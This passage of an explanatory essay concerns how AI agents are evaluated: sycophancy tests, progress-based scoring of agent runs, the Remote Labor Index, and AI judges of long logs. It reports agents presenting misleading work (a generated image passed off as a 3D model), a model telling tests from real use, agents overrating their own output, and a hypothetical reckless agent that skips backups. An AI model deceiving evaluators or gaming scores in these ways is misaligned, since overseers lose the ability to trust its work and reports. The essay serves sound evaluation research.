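According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback remains central to training, but developers now often combine it with artificial examples based on written principles. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They then trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down those values. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points.

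The same researchers built a test of 3,298 messages that invite a model to agree when agreement may be inappropriate. Across 14 models, adding a description of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising, slightly more often. Testing for both matters because a developer could otherwise reduce sycophancy by making the model disagree with everyone.

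Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Measurements on real conversations would help check whether test results apply to real use. OpenAI already estimates how often GPT-5.5 would produce prohibited content on a sample that resembles real user traffic. Sycophancy would be harder to estimate this way because the developer would need to know when the user was wrong.

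## Scoring long runs by AI agents

A user can read a whole chat reply before rating it, but few people read everything an agent did over several hours. An agent that redesigns a bathroom may open hundreds of files and redo its drawings many times. The client sees the finished drawings and perhaps the agent's summary. The weight each part of the run gets in the client's rating then depends less on memory than on which parts are visible.

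A summary also has the same problem as the shopping chatbot, because the agent under review shapes the reviewer's impression. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports tests of agents on freelance projects, says that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output and rarely examine it critically.

### All the weight on the last state

The usual score for an agent's run is a pass or a fail. In the weighted sum for a judgment of T moments, this sets w_T to 1 and every earlier weight to 0:

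J = u_T, where u_T is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail

Scoring an agent's runs by success rate is recency weighting with a recency factor b of 0, so the agent's first step gets no weight. In the allocator game, even the participants who learned late about their choice gave the first round a little weight.

Putting all the weight on the final state is harmless when that state preserves the effects of everything that came before. For example, if an agent deletes a file in the first minute and the test checks for that file hours later, the agent fails. But the score misses damage from an early step if the test doesn't check for it. If developers also train the agent on this score, the training doesn't discourage such damage. Training on end-weighted labels has a similar but weaker effect.

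A pass-or-fail score also discards information that could distinguish two agents. If two agents each pass 90 percent of tasks independently, they get the same result on 82 percent of them. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) measured how often such ties occur in the logs of five families of benchmarks, most of which test language-model agents on tasks such as coding, office work and text adventures. On average, two agents tied on 74.9 percent of tasks, so only about 25 in every 100 tasks distinguished them.

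### Comparing runs by when they made progress

Diaz instead compares two runs of the same task by how early each agent made progress. A program makes the comparison from the logs, without human raters, so the results show what a score can capture about a run but not how people would judge it.

The method records progress on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is success. Progress can never fall. The time-to-return for a level of progress is the first step at which the agent reached it, or infinity if it never did. Suppose a task has four equal parts:

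| Progress | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at which agent X reaches it | 2 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| Step at which agent Y reaches it | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |

Both agents succeed, so their success rates tie. Diaz proposes three rules for choosing between them.

*Lexicographic return* compares agents at the highest level they reached at different times. Here that is the top level, so Y ranks higher because it finished ten steps sooner.

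*Return-paired preference* compares arrival times at every level and weights each comparison by the amount of progress it covers. X arrived first at three of the four levels, so it wins by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

*Interval-paired preference* compares how long each new piece of progress took. X needed 2, 4, 4 and 20 steps for the four parts, and Y needed 10, 2, 2 and 6. Y was faster on three of the four parts, so it wins by 0.5.

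The rules give different results because they weight time differently, although none has an explicit setting for this. A client who can use nothing until the job is complete has reason to choose the first rule, while one who can use each part as it arrives has reason to choose the second.

All three rules reduced ties to about 35 percent. An arbitrary rule could also reduce ties, so Diaz ran two checks. The first compared pairs of runs from the same model, and none of the rules produced a statistically significant difference. The second used three simple grid tasks in which a planner with full knowledge of the task acted perfectly. Diaz made 19 progressively worse versions of the planner by replacing more of its actions with random ones, so the correct order was known.

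| Measure | Ties on benchmark tasks | Known pairs in the right order | Right order and statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.9% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Progress reached by the end | 49.7% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Success divided by number of steps | 63.4% | 91.8% | 48.1% |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | 33.9% | 94.0% | 47.2% |
| Lexicographic return | 33.9% | 95.6% | 61.4% |
| Return-paired preference | 34.8% | 94.2% | 63.7% |
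| Interval-paired preference | 35.1% | 95.8% | 62.5% |

Much of the gain requires only a step count. One family of benchmarks, mostly for coding, recorded only whether the agent succeeded and how many steps it took. With this data, all three rules reduce to preferring the agent that succeeded in fewer steps, and ties still fell from 75 to 37 percent.

### Preferring earlier success without a discount rate

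An ordinary discounted return reduced ties just as much, so the drop in ties is not an argument against discounting. Diaz objects that choosing a discount rate assumes more knowledge than we have. Following the review by Frederick and colleagues, Diaz separates temporal preference from temporal discounting. Temporal preference means that, of two runs with the same result, the one that reaches it earlier is better, which requires only that the discount factor γ be below 1. Discounting also specifies how much better, so it requires a value for γ, and the right value may differ between kinds of work and change over time.

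Diaz uses five tasks to show what can go wrong when developers report success and speed as separate averages:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 2 steps | 1 step | B |
| Tasks 2, 3 and 4 | 11 steps each | 10 steps each | B |
| Task 5 | 1 step | failed | A |
| Success rate | 100% | 80% | A |
| Average steps when successful | 7.2 | 7.75 | A |

Agent A looks better on both averages, although B did better on four of the five tasks. The speed average is misleading because B failed the shortest task, so its average leaves that task out. On the four tasks that both agents completed, A averaged 8.75 steps and B averaged 7.75.

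Diaz concludes that the averages wrongly favour A. That is right about speed, but less clear overall, because A finished everything and B did not. Counting wins treats B's failure on task 5 as no worse than A's one-step delay on task 1. Discounting keeps the difference in size. If each success is worth 1 and loses value by a factor of γ per step, A's total exceeds B's by

γ² − 3γ¹⁰(1 − γ)

This is positive for every γ above 0, so no degree of impatience would make B the better agent. Someone who cares a great deal about speed also cares about A's single-step success. The preference rules don't require a discount rate, but they don't account for the size of each advantage. That probably also explains why they did better in the last column of the table of measures, because an agent that is always slightly faster gets a full win every time.

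### Eleven minutes for each project

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and product designs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. Evaluators see the client's brief, the professional's work and the agent's finished work, and they do not consider how the agent produced it. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority of three evaluators decides the result. Each judgment takes 11.4 minutes on average, or about one minute for every two and a half hours of the professional's work.

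The best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, and Fable 5.2, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), scored 41.3 percent in November. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also gave agents better software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts for its July tests.

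Evaluators' judgments become harder as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but nearly all the agents' work failed at that stage. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of products would agree 95 percent of the time, but only 52 percent of the time if each accepted a random 41.3 percent. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

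Even the finished product can mislead an evaluator who looks at only part of it. For the bathroom project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but an evaluator had to open the model to see that it was crude and misshapen.

An automated judge often misses such problems. The Center for AI Safety built one that could open files in professional software, and adjusted it until its pass rate on four earlier models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's products, while people accepted 6.25 percent, so people had rejected at least 65 percent of the products it accepted. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for tracking progress, but accepting so many bad products makes it risky as a source of training rewards.

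Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on this test would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

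### Judges that read the whole run

The obvious remedy is to have a person or a model read the run. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and reward models do this. Each of 1,171 test items contained two runs of the same task, including the agent's use of software tools, and the judge had to pick the better one. The runs had between 2 and 64 turns. The best judge averaged 70 percent accuracy across task categories, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy dropped sharply once the input exceeded about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and several judges then did worse than chance. A run of several hours can easily exceed that length.

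Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a time weighting for requests that an agent should refuse. The worst unsafe episode determines the label, however well the rest of the run went. An agent that starts to help with something harmful and refuses later is therefore marked down, even though a judge who looked only at the ending would approve.

The models tested as judges often made a different error, failing to penalise an agent that behaved well for many turns and then did something unsafe at the end. Recency weighting and the peak-end rule would not produce this error, but averaging could. Nine turns worth 1 each and a final turn worth −5 have an average of 0.4, which still looks like decent work. Alternatively, the judges may just have overlooked the last step.

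Judges who saw how the agent worked made errors that judges who saw only the result could not make. They tended to reward agents for using tools when a direct answer would have been better. They also gave credit for retrying a failed command without changing anything. An agent trained on such judgments could earn reward for activity that doesn't improve the result.

Wang and colleagues had pairs of people check 291 of the items, and the checkers agreed well on which run was better. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a late mistake counted for more. Neither Diaz nor Mazeika and colleagues measured recency or peak effects in people who review long agent runs. The human evidence on those effects comes from studies of pain, films, payments and other short or simple records, and it may not apply to someone who skims a log.

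A researcher could test this with a log of 200 steps in which the agent deletes a folder and then restores it from a backup. One group of evaluators would see the accident at step 20 and another at step 180, with the same finished product. Lower ratings for the late accident would indicate recency weighting. The effect could be large even if b is close to 1, because at b = 0.99 the early accident would have a fifth of the late one's weight. A third group could see ten smaller accidents that add up to the same damage. If this group gave higher ratings than people who saw one large accident, that would suggest a peak effect.

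### Time saved and time measured

Taking part in the work doesn't guarantee a good sense of how long it took. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers who maintained open-source software. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results correspond to these times:

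| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the study | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The programmers still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down. This differs from duration neglect because their estimate of the time was wrong. The estimate was also hard to make, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A programmer could have remembered the AI-assisted work accurately but overestimated how long the task would have taken without AI.

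The slowdown applied to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less time (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger than these estimates, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were less likely to be in the experiment.

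Self-reported speedups are larger. In a survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026), which would cut 100 minutes of work to 33. The 18 percent reduction in the follow-up would cut it to 82. The two figures come from different people, tasks and dates, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. But METR doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported, and its staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

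Supervisors are better off taking an agent's durations from the log, because a feeling that the agent worked quickly is weak evidence, even from someone who watched the run.

### Costs that a finished product hides

Some risky steps succeed by luck. Suppose one agent changes a client's database without making a backup. It finishes 98 percent of its projects and destroys the client's data in the other 2 percent. A more careful agent makes the backup, sometimes runs out of time, and finishes 96 percent. The reckless agent has the higher success rate. But if losing a client's data does ten times as much harm as finishing a project does good, 100 projects are worth 98 − 20 = 78 with the reckless agent and 96 with the careful one. In a test of 50 projects, the reckless agent would have a 36 percent chance of causing no accidents, and it would then appear perfect.

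An evaluator can catch this only by judging the step on the risk it carried when the agent took it. Knox and colleagues' version of regret for uncertain outcomes does this. Diaz's rules would not help. Progress under them can't fall, so damage outside the task's goals doesn't lower the score, and an agent that uses a step to make a backup scores lower than an otherwise identical agent that skips it. Diaz acknowledges that earlier success may not be desirable in every kind of work.

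Needless actions are a smaller problem but probably a more common one. An agent may call a paid service it doesn't need or send a client five emails where one would do. The success rate doesn't reflect this. Comparing step counts penalises the delay, but not the bill or the client's annoyance. Someone who reads the log could notice both, if they don't mistake activity for diligence as the model judges did.

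Maintenance costs arise after the run ends, so an evaluator can only predict them, even after reading the log perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, because evaluators would have had to wait. They also left out the hidden parts of software systems, which are hard to inspect in a web browser and often need years of upkeep. The average project in the index cost 633 dollars when a professional did it. If an agent produces an equally acceptable version for 50 dollars, the client saves 583 dollars on the day of delivery. If that version costs 50 dollars a month more to maintain, the saving is gone within a year. The client could eventually work out from the repair bills which version was cheaper, but an evaluator with eleven minutes on the day of delivery would not have those bills.
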